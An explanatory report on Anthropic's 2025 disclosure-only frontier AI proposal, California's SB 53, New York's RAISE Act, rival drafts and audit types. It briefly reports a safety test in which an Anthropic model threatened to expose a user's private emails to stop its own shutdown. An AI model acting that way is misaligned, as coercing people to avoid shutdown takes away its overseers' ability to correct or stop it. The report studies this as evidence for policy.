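# What Critics Said Was Missing from Anthropic's 2025 Frontier AI Transparency Proposal

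## The July 2025 proposal and the two state laws

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, proposed a short law for the largest AI developers. It would require them to publish a document describing how they handle the most serious risks from their models, follow it, and be truthful about whether they had done so. Such rules are often called disclosure-only because they govern what companies reveal but let them choose their own safety measures. Critics object that this relies too much on the companies' own word.

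Anthropic set out the plan in a two-page outline, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, and introduced it in a post on its website, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Both documents concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or doing serious damage while acting on its own. California and New York have since enacted broadly similar laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

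### The freeze on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the ban covered any state law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, except laws that impose criminal penalties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties, so the House version would have covered them.

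The Senate passes budget bills through a special procedure called reconciliation, and the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state that wanted additional federal money for broadband would have to pause its AI rules. The freeze was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, a post on the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy.

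Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the opponents in June with an opinion piece in the New York Times. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO: GOP AI regulation proposal 'too blunt'*, he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked the White House and Congress for a national transparency standard instead. Developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models and publish them, along with the steps they planned to take against the risks they found. Until the standard existed, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which it could later supersede. Most of what Anthropic proposed a month later is already in that article.

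Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a milder version that cut the freeze to five years and exempted certain state laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night voting session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the freeze, and President Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July. Anthropic published its proposal three days later.

At that point the states could legislate, and no federal standard seemed imminent. In its July post, Anthropic offered the plan for use "at the federal, state, or international level". By the end of the year, in a post published shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company described the plan more narrowly as "a framework for federal legislation". This change matters to the later argument over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

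### The two-page text

The outline has four parts: scope, duties before deployment, transparency, and enforcement. Many of its provisions are only one line long, so a legislature would have had to draft a good deal more text.

The law would apply to companies that develop frontier models. A legislature would identify these companies by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue, and spending on research and development. The outline gives no number for any of these. Start-ups and very small companies would be exempt, based on their revenue or research spending.

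**The safety framework.** Covered companies would have to "develop and follow" a Secure Development Framework before they deploy a model. This is Anthropic's name for what California and New York call a frontier AI framework. Safety framework is a convenient name for all of them: a company's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The outline confines catastrophic risk to two kinds of threat. One comes from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other from models that cause significant harm by acting autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. Seven minimum standards follow:

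1. The framework identifies the models to which it applies.
2. It describes how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including the standards, capability evaluations and mitigations it will use.
3. It sets out a process for changing the framework.
4. It names a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance.
5. It describes how employees can raise concerns about the framework, and what protects them from retaliation.
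6. The company confirms separately, before it deploys a frontier model, that it has put the framework into practice.
7. The company keeps copies of the framework and its updates for at least five years.

The first five items are contents of a document, and the last two are things the company must do. Nearly all the safety requirements are in item 2, which lets the developer choose the tests, danger thresholds and countermeasures. Earlier, the outline calls for the framework to address "unreasonable" catastrophic risks. That is the only word that might hold a company to an outside standard, and Anthropic did not define it. A company that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it would probably comply, unless an attorney general could persuade a court that the framework ignored an unreasonable risk.

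Similarly, item 3 calls for a process to revise the framework but doesn't limit what the revisions can change, so a company could lawfully weaken its framework as long as it followed its own procedure and published the result.

The company would have to post its current safety framework on a public website. When it deployed a new model, or gave an existing model a substantial new capability, it would also have to publish a system card summarising the model's testing, the results and the safeguards around it. Outside readers could then compare the general promises in the framework with the card's record of what the company did for that model. Finally, the company would self-certify on a public website that it was complying with its framework.

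Under these provisions, a developer with a published framework would release a model roughly as follows. It would run the evaluations the framework prescribes and apply any mitigations the framework's rules require based on the results. It would confirm that it had implemented the framework, though the outline does not specify to whom. It would then deploy the model and publish the system card at the same time. The public would first see the test results on the day of release, as would the government, as far as the outline indicates.

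A company could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. It would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction in the public version.

**Enforcement.** The proposal's three-line enforcement section would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. It would authorise "the attorney general" to seek civil penalties for material violations, but give companies 30 days to fix a violation and avoid the penalty. Anthropic did not suggest a penalty amount or specify whether it meant the federal attorney general or a state's, which fits a plan meant for any level of government. It is also unclear whether the 30-day period would apply to intentionally false statements, which the public may have relied on before the company corrects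 them.

### Where the post and the outline differ

Many readers will have seen the proposal only through the post, which is looser than the outline. The post includes figures that the outline lacks. As examples it had discussed internally, Anthropic gave a cut-off of annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or annual research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. It invited start-ups to comment on these figures and wanted them reviewed regularly. The post does not mention an attorney general, civil penalties, a cure period, the responsible officer or the five-year retention of records.

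Press coverage left out different parts of the proposal. Axios, which got the announcement from Anthropic and treated transparency rules as a light-touch approach to policy, reported the $100 million figure and the ban on lying, but not who would enforce it. thehorseman's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), an AI policy newsletter that worked from the two pages, mentioned the attorney general and the 30 days but gave no dollar figures.

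Some differences between the post and the outline would change the law's effect. In the post, the framework "must include" weapons of mass destruction and misaligned autonomy, which leaves room for other risks, whereas the outline's definition reads as a closed list. The post allows redactions to system cards to protect safety and security, and the outline also allows them for trade secrets and confidential business information. The post targets enforcement at companies guilty of "purposeful misconduct". The outline's wording is somewhat broader, because a statement can be materially misleading without being intended to mislead.

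The post and the outline also treat whistleblowers differently. The post relies on existing whistleblower law, which would protect employees who expose lies about the framework because such lies would be illegal. The outline goes further and would require each framework to describe channels for raising concerns and protections from retaliation. By the end of the year, Anthropic was summarising the July plan as if it had also made it unlawful to punish employees who raise concerns about violations, but neither July document explicitly contains that prohibition.

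### What the companies already did

Little of this would have been new to the companies it covered. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other developers followed. The policy describes how the company manages extreme risks from its models and informs decisions about developing and deploying them. In the July post, Anthropic likened the proposed Secure Development Framework to its own policy and to those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was also already publishing system cards with its new models.

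The proposal would therefore have changed companies' legal obligations more than their practices. A company could no longer have dropped its framework altogether, and falsely claiming to follow it would have been illegal. Anthropic presented this as the proposal's purpose. Critics can object that a rule the leading companies already satisfy does little to change how they behave.

Complying with California's law was a small step for Anthropic. The company wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. By Anthropic's own account, much of the new framework evolved from practices it had followed for years.

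### California's SB 53

On 9 July 2025, two days after Anthropic's post, California state senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned his bill SB 53 into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the recommendations of a group of AI experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

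The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish a short report with each model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

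California's $500 million revenue threshold is five times the figure Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic also suggested an alternative test based on spending, which would cover a laboratory that spends billions of dollars but sells almost nothing. That laboratory falls outside California's upper tier. The threshold may change, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

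The statute's documentation requirements stay close to existing practice. It defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a developer can meet the reporting duty by putting the required information in a system card. The statute defines catastrophic risk more precisely than Anthropic's outline does, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Besides weapons and loss of control, the definition covers cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

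Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the act. Developers must file their required reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law has had two very different texts. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, the month before Anthropic's proposal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that this was a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. By the time she signed, Hochul had agreed with the legislature to replace most of the act.

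She used a chapter amendment. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it on condition that the legislature amends it with a second bill in the next session. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), an explainer from Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors the state government, gives a made-up example. The legislature votes to cut a limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000, the governor signs the bill, and the legislature then raises the limit to $12,000, as agreed beforehand. The first bill is the law until the governor signs the second. The parties negotiate in private, and as far as Reinvent Albany knows, their agreement isn't legally binding.

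In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected to the first bill's "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and the sponsors won some stricter terms back. The resulting bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article that the first bill created and replaces it with a new one. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

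The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. So it appears to have been formally in force for about a week before the amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

Accounts of the RAISE Act from 2025 describe rules that no developer will have to follow. The clearest example is the act's scope. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. A cheaper model could also qualify if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's outputs (knowledge distillation) at a computing cost above $5 million. The law would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The final version drops all of these spending tests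 and adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. City & State pointed out that this change benefits start-ups with a lot of venture capital and few sales, as well as Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues.

Some later summaries are incomplete too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists three changes: the revenue threshold, lower penalties and the later start. It leaves out a fourth that matters more to this debate. The first text banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final text has no such ban.

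The final act applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, receives developers' reports and can write rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts with the narrower role of California's agency. The Attorney General sues for the main penalties. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (November 2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James had set up a dedicated AI unit and that the new office had opened registration for large frontier developers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

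### Four omissions

Anthropic's two-page outline lacks four things that critics of disclosure-only laws look for. It has no provision for an independent audit, so nobody outside the company would check a developer's self-certification. A developer that lost control of a model, or had one stolen, would have no duty to report the incident to the government. Developers would have to carry out the tests in their own frameworks, but no public authority would require particular tests or set a standard that a model must meet before release. An attorney general could seek a fine from a company that broke the rules, but people injured by a model would gain no new right to compensation.

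## Why Anthropic asked for disclosure only

Anthropic defended its short proposal mostly on grounds of timing. There was still no agreement on how to test frontier models or what standard they should meet, and in its July post, Anthropic said it expected the work on both to take "months to years". It proposed a disclosure law as an interim step.

Anthropic had made a similar argument earlier in 2025, in its response to a draft report on frontier AI by Governor Newsom's expert group. It pointed out that no law required a frontier developer to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and that some developers therefore had none. The full case for disclosure includes claims about testing, standards, evidence and politics, some of which are stronger than others.

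### Tests go out of date

Anthropic wrote in the July post that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier. According to Fortune (2025), it said on its new safety evaluations page that older tests become saturated, meaning they stop "showing meaningful differences" between models. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the score no longer helps identify the dangerous ones. If a legislature had written such a test into law, companies would have had to keep running it long after it stopped being useful.

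This is a good reason to keep named tests out of a statute, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of safety rule. A legislature can prohibit an unacceptable level of risk and let developers choose how to measure it, as New York did in the original version of the RAISE Act. It can also let an agency choose the tests and replace them as they become outdated.

Outdated tests are a problem for disclosure too. A system card reports the results of whatever tests the developer picked, and readers learn little from a good score on an obsolete one. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic's Transparency Framework*, an unsigned post on a marketing firm's blog, accuses Anthropic of shielding companies from oversight by making specific requirements "obsolete by design". That seems unfair, since tests do saturate. But Anthropic didn't explain in July how anyone would decide that testing had matured enough for firmer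 rules.

### Rules that are hard to change

The worry about standards is that a law would freeze whatever companies were doing when it passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei later gave an example from Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, the least important items are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% figure looks illustrative. A company can rewrite its own policy when this happens, but changing a law is much harder.

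He also drew on two older arguments about regulation. The first, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. The second, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma also supports the other side, because a government that waits until it understands a technology may have lost the chance to control it easily.

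Supporters of firmer rules answer that a law can provide for its own revision. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan of this kind, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. Under the plan, the federal government would set binding safety standards for each developer's framework, developing them in cycles with industry and basing them on industry's best practices. ARI argues that there is no transparency if only the frontier companies can judge whether the standards have kept up.

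Anthropic soon accepted part of this answer. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, it suggested strengthening the bill by letting regulators update the rules as the technology changed. It also suggested that developers give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and warned that a threshold based only on computing power might miss some powerful models. The July post had also called for standards that adapt as a consensus emerges, but the two-page outline did not assign anyone to adapt them.

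The worry about lock-in is partly justified, because an agency that writes technical standards needs staff who understand the newest models, and developers hold most of that knowledge. But the lock-in argument is a stronger reason to be careful about who sets the standards and how often they revise them than to have no standards.

### Evidence first, stricter rules later

Anthropic also expected disclosure to help lawmakers write better rules later. In its response to the California draft, the company called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base" and thought it would also raise consumer trust and lead companies to compete on safety. In the July post it acknowledged that people disagree about whether and when models could cause catastrophes. Published frameworks and system cards would help policymakers decide whether they needed to do more.

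Amodei had made the same argument in the New York Times in June. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he compared safety tests to wind tunnel trials, which reveal an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it. In one such test, Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless he cancelled a plan to shut it down. Amodei argued that if every leading developer had to publish its testing methods and safeguards, the public and legislators could follow how capable the models were becoming and judge whether to act.

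In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic described the Californian expert group's approach as "trust but verify" and credited the bill with putting that into practice through disclosure rather than technical mandates. Disclosure allows some verification. Researchers can test a released model and compare the results with its system card, and an employee who knows that a published claim is false can report it.

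An outsider can't tell from a system card whether the company ran a test properly, left out an embarrassing result or redacted too much. Lawmakers would learn about the risks mainly from the companies they might later regulate, which is why critics ask for independent audits.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. In its response to the California draft, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI systems "perhaps as early as the end of 2026". SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. If Anthropic's forecast was right, evidence-gathering would have barely begun when the systems arrived, and a second law would still have to be passed.

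Amodei conceded much of this in June 2026. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here", that it was time to move beyond transparency to binding regulation, and that he worried policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic also wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that introduced its new framework.

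The evidence Amodei found most striking was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity. He didn't credit filings under any transparency law, and California's law had been in force for only about five months. A defender of the July proposal can fairly say that Anthropic asked for stricter rules once evidence arrived, as it had said might be necessary. But that evidence came from a leap in what models could do, and it came faster than the legislation.

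### What could pass, and what companies could withdraw

Amodei later gave a political reason that Anthropic had left out of the July post. He wrote that transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection on jobs had "felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill whose troubles Anthropic blamed on "prescriptive technical mandates". He signed SB 53 a year later, and New York and Illinois followed.

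New York's experience fits Amodei's explanation less well. Its legislature passed the stricter version of the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul had it weakened, so many legislators there were ready for more than disclosure. In Washington, even disclosure made little progress at first. After the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic wrote that it wished the plan had done more on transparency.

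Critics also worry that a light law uses up the political will for a stronger one. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, warned in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that a later Anthropic bill, which leaked in October 2026, could forestall stronger regulation. SB 53 has not had that effect so far, since New York's sponsors still won some stricter terms. A federal law that displaced state laws would pose a greater risk of this.

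The most convincing part of Anthropic's case is that a law would stop companies from cutting back on what they already disclose. In its SB 53 endorsement, the company warned that as models grew more powerful, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. There was already a sign of this in spring 2025, when Fortune reported that Google had published the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome".

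Under Anthropic's outline, Google would have had to publish the card at the time of release. But the 30-day cure period would probably let a company release a model, wait for the attorney general to complain, and then publish the card. The outline would have made it illegal to abandon system cards but might not have done much to prevent late ones. It also requires only a summary, so a card with little detail could still comply.

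A law of this kind also protects only the practices it lists. According to CryptoSlate's summary of his New York Times essay, Amodei cited two voluntary practices at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publishing safety policies and giving independent researchers early access to models. The July outline would have required the first but not the second. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, which nothing in the outline would have prevented.

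### Dean Ball's draft statute

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, started from similar premises and drafted a complete federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). Its opening provisions reject "prescriptive regulation of technology development" while the technology is young, and would apply transparency rules only to the largest developers. But Ball also relies on tort law, under which people sue for compensation when someone's carelessness injures them. He considers tort law better suited to fast-changing technology than fixed regulations or licences. Anthropic's outline doesn't mention it.

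Ball's safety framework would be far more specific than Anthropic's. It would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years. They would have to publish the capability levels they consider dangerous, how they measure them, what they will do when a model reaches one, and the criteria for stopping training or deployment. They would also have to describe the limits of their tests, their use of outside evaluators, their plans for handling serious incidents, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Developers would still choose the thresholds, but readers could see when a model had passed one and check whether the developer had done what it promised.

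Ball's bill is not stricter on every point. It does not separately require a system card with each new model or expressly require companies to follow their published frameworks. The second gap may matter less than it seems because violating the bill's disclosure rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken public promises as deceptive.

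Ball's bill limits the 30-day grace period to trivial or technical defects in a good-faith effort to comply, while Anthropic's grace period has no such limit. The bill would also let the FTC write rules and incorporate technical guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, which provides a way to update the requirements as the science changes that Anthropic's outline lacks.

He adds a duty unrelated to catastrophes. Companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, whose products children might foreseeably use, would have to publish a specification of how their models are supposed to behave. So would developers of language models designed mainly for children.

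In return, states could not impose new obligations for three years on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: pricing algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, mental health, and disclosure itself. Ball calls this a learning period, and it would apparently block much of a law like SB 53. His draft weakens the case for a law with as little detail as Anthropic's, since he shared the company's fear of rigid rules but still specified what a safety framework must contain.

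### Jack Clark and Alex Bores on the RAISE Act

A month before the July proposal, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, wrote a thread on X describing the company's concerns about New York's RAISE Act. The legislature had just passed the first version of the bill, which went beyond disclosure. Business groups were already lobbying against it. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted a veto and that the US Chamber of Commerce called the bill rushed, although Transformer had been covering it since January.

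Clark argued that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply, and that a developer might not get a chance to fix a deficient safety plan before enforcement began. He thought 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting a vaguely defined safety incident and would lead to needless reports. He also warned that multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". He wrote that any state bill should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive", and that ideally there would be a single national rule.

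Alex Bores, the state assembly member who wrote the bill, replied that parts of the thread were misleading. He said the warning about smaller companies repeated a falsehood spread by "an army of lobbyists", because the act would cover only companies that spent over $100 million on computing for their frontier models. He added that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that the 72-hour deadline matched the one for cyber incidents in the financial industry, and that the first report could be short. He called attorney general enforcement combined with a right to cure "effectively toothless".

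Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. A firm that can spend $100 million on computing is hardly small, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2025), a legal research organisation, agreed at the time that both RAISE and SB 1047 dealt with the worry about start-ups. LawAI also argued there that insisting on federal law alone would produce worse AI regulation. Clark's point about fines is harder to dismiss, because Bores relied on how courts usually behave, not on a limit in the text. The definitions and the deadline belong to the separate dispute over incident reporting.

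The July outline partly resembles the bill Clark would have preferred. It allows time to correct violations and requires no incident reports. It also relies on the same enforcement scheme that Bores had called toothless a few weeks earlier. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped pass, but the final law is the amended version.

### Reactions to the July proposal

Criticism of the July proposal is hard to attribute to named people. Bores was defending his own bill before the proposal existed, and other prominent critics objected to Anthropic's lobbying in general or to later bills. Comments on the two-page text itself came largely from newsletters and trade sites, and several were neutral or friendly.

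According to Winsome Marketing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the proposal as a move "from whether we should have AI regulations to what those regulations should be". ARI was praising the change in the debate, which doesn't commit it to the proposal's details. In *GLEWs Views*, AI commentator Gregory Lewandowski saw the plan as a significant shift in the industry's approach to self-regulation. Axios wondered how many ideas "born of AI companies themselves" would appear in the White House's plan. On 15 July thehorseman called the proposal "very light on detail", but accepted that Anthropic had done this on purpose to keep it flexible.

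Winsome Marketing published the most extensive criticism in an undated post. It objects that companies would certify their own compliance and that the exceptions for trade secrets and confidential information could let them withhold almost any meaningful technical detail. It also objects that a law about catastrophes would ignore common harms such as biased algorithms, privacy violations and lost jobs.

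The post is less reliable on enforcement because it overlooks the civil penalties. It describes the ban on false statements as a criminal standard and the only means of enforcement. The post still concludes that the plan is clearly better than having no rules.

### Whose interests the proposal served

Winsome Marketing mainly criticised Anthropic for asking the government to require what the company was already doing. Anthropic would look responsible with little extra effort, while future competitors would face a new burden once they grew large enough. Winsome Marketing argued that even the exemption for start-ups could benefit Anthropic, since business customers might come to expect formal safety programmes and prefer the large companies that had them.

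Some readers had raised the same suspicion about Amodei's June essay. One commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) described the established companies' attitude as "Don't let anyone do anything we wouldn't do", and thought regulation was really needed for what they would not do voluntarily.

The best-known version of this criticism came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, on 14 October 2025. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was frightening governments into rules that would favour it over its competitors. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was replying to a post by Clark and attacking Anthropic's advocacy as a whole. Pietsch's short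 report doesn't mention the July proposal.

A week later, Amodei (2025) defended the company's aims in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, saying they included "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had tried to minimise "collateral damage" by exempting smaller companies that were unlikely to build frontier models, and gave SB 53 and RAISE as examples.

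The charge is weak as it applies to start-ups, because the July proposal exempted them until they grew large. Winsome Marketing offered no evidence that customers would punish exempt companies, and those companies could still publish a safety framework voluntarily. Anthropic had also just opposed the freeze on state laws that Microsoft and Meta wanted.

The suspicion is more plausible when applied to what the proposal left out. Anthropic chose duties that it already met and criticised a state bill that would have imposed others. It had an interest in making competitors publish what it already published, and the public would have benefited from that too. But a company also has an interest in staying free to change course. Anthropic already used outside testers in 2025, so a requirement to do so would have added little burden at the time. Leaving outside testing voluntary left the company free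 to refuse it later.

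## Independent audits

Critics who want outsiders to check AI developers usually ask for audits, but the word covers several kinds of check, and a company can pass one and fail another. The July 2025 proposal, the 2026 Illinois law and the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 each rely on a different kind.

### Four kinds of check

Self-certification is a company's own statement that it has followed its safety framework. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence.

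In a compliance audit, an outside party checks whether the company did what its framework or the law required. The auditor might read test records, look up who approved a release and interview staff. The auditor does not judge whether the framework was any good.

An independent evaluator forms their own view of how risky a model is. They can run different tests than the company did, disagree with its danger thresholds and reject its conclusion.

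Voluntary outside testing is usually narrower. A company lets an outside group try a model on terms the company accepts, and the group reports what it found. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried before could solve. METR would have needed to write harder tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic decided how much METR saw. Relying partly on "a small amount" of extra information from the company, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It called the evaluation preliminary.

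The checks can give different results. Suppose the only test for biological risk in a developer's framework is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions about viruses, and the framework requires extra safeguards for any model that answers at least 90% correctly. A new model gets 84%. The company records the result, the responsible officer signs off, and the model goes on sale without extra safeguards. Its system card gives the score.

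A compliance auditor would check the records, find that the company ran the test, applied the threshold and published the result, and pass the company. The company's self-certification would also be true. An independent evaluator might instead ask volunteers with no laboratory experience to plan a procedure with and without the model's help, and find that they do far better with it. The evaluator could then conclude that the model was unsafe to release as it was, and that a score of 90% on a quiz had little to do with the danger.

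Conversely, a company that promised ten tests but ran only nine would fail the audit even if its model was harmless and an evaluator had no concerns about it.

Compliance audits are still worth having because an auditor can establish that a company broke a promise without first deciding what counts as safe. This is useful while experts disagree about how to measure safety, a disagreement Anthropic itself cited in arguing for a light-touch law.

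### What the July 2025 proposal relied on instead

Anthropic did not expect the public simply to believe the certificates. Its outline sets up a sequence that would make a false one risky:

1. The company publishes its safety framework, so anyone can read what it has promised.
2. It certifies publicly that it is complying.
3. The law prohibits intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance.
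4. An employee who knows that the certificate is false can report it.
5. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the company does not correct the violation in time.

The fourth step depends on the third. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law. California's general statute, for example, covers employees with reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a legal violation. If a company skipped a test that it had only promised voluntarily, it might have broken no law, and an employee who reported it might have had no protection. That is why Anthropic wanted to make lying about the test illegal. This approach relies on the company's own employees, so it needs no inspectors.

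The sequence fails when nobody inside the company knows that anything is wrong. If an engineer gives a model the wrong tools before a hacking test, for example, the model could score lower than it should. The company would then publish the score and certify in good faith that it ran the test. No employee would have anything to report, so no attorney general would hear about it. An outsider who checked the test set-up might have caught the mistake.

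Careless misstatements are a harder case because the outline's ban could cover them, while the July post called for enforcement aimed at deliberate ones. California's SB 53 exempts a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption is fair to the person who signs, but the error stays in the public record until somebody finds it.

An employee may also see a real danger that involves no lie. In the invented case above, a scientist at the company might correctly think the virus quiz was worthless, but the company's statement that it followed its framework would still be true. The ban in the outline covers only statements about compliance with the framework, so it would not apply to a company that described a model as much safer than its staff believed, as long as the company had run the tests it promised.

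Some commitments are also too vague to break. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites published frameworks with wording such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could not fault a company that used this wording for never consulting an outside expert.

The California Legislature closed some of these gaps in SB 53. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, regardless of what the developer's framework says. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers may not use contracts to silence them, and large developers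 must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who win retaliation lawsuits can recover attorney's fees.

Illinois's law has similar protections. In both states, they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or accountant who found a false certificate would probably not qualify and would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Large developers in Illinois must send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and brief officers and directors every quarter, except anyone implicated in the report.

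All of this still depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to speak up. The strongest reason for adding an auditor is that an auditor looks for problems whether or not anyone has complained.

Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI safety laws, objected to self-certification, describing "a situation where the AI companies grade their own homework", according to the website AnIntent. He was talking about American law after California's law took effect but before Illinois acted, not about Anthropic's July proposal.

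### What California and New York ask about outsiders

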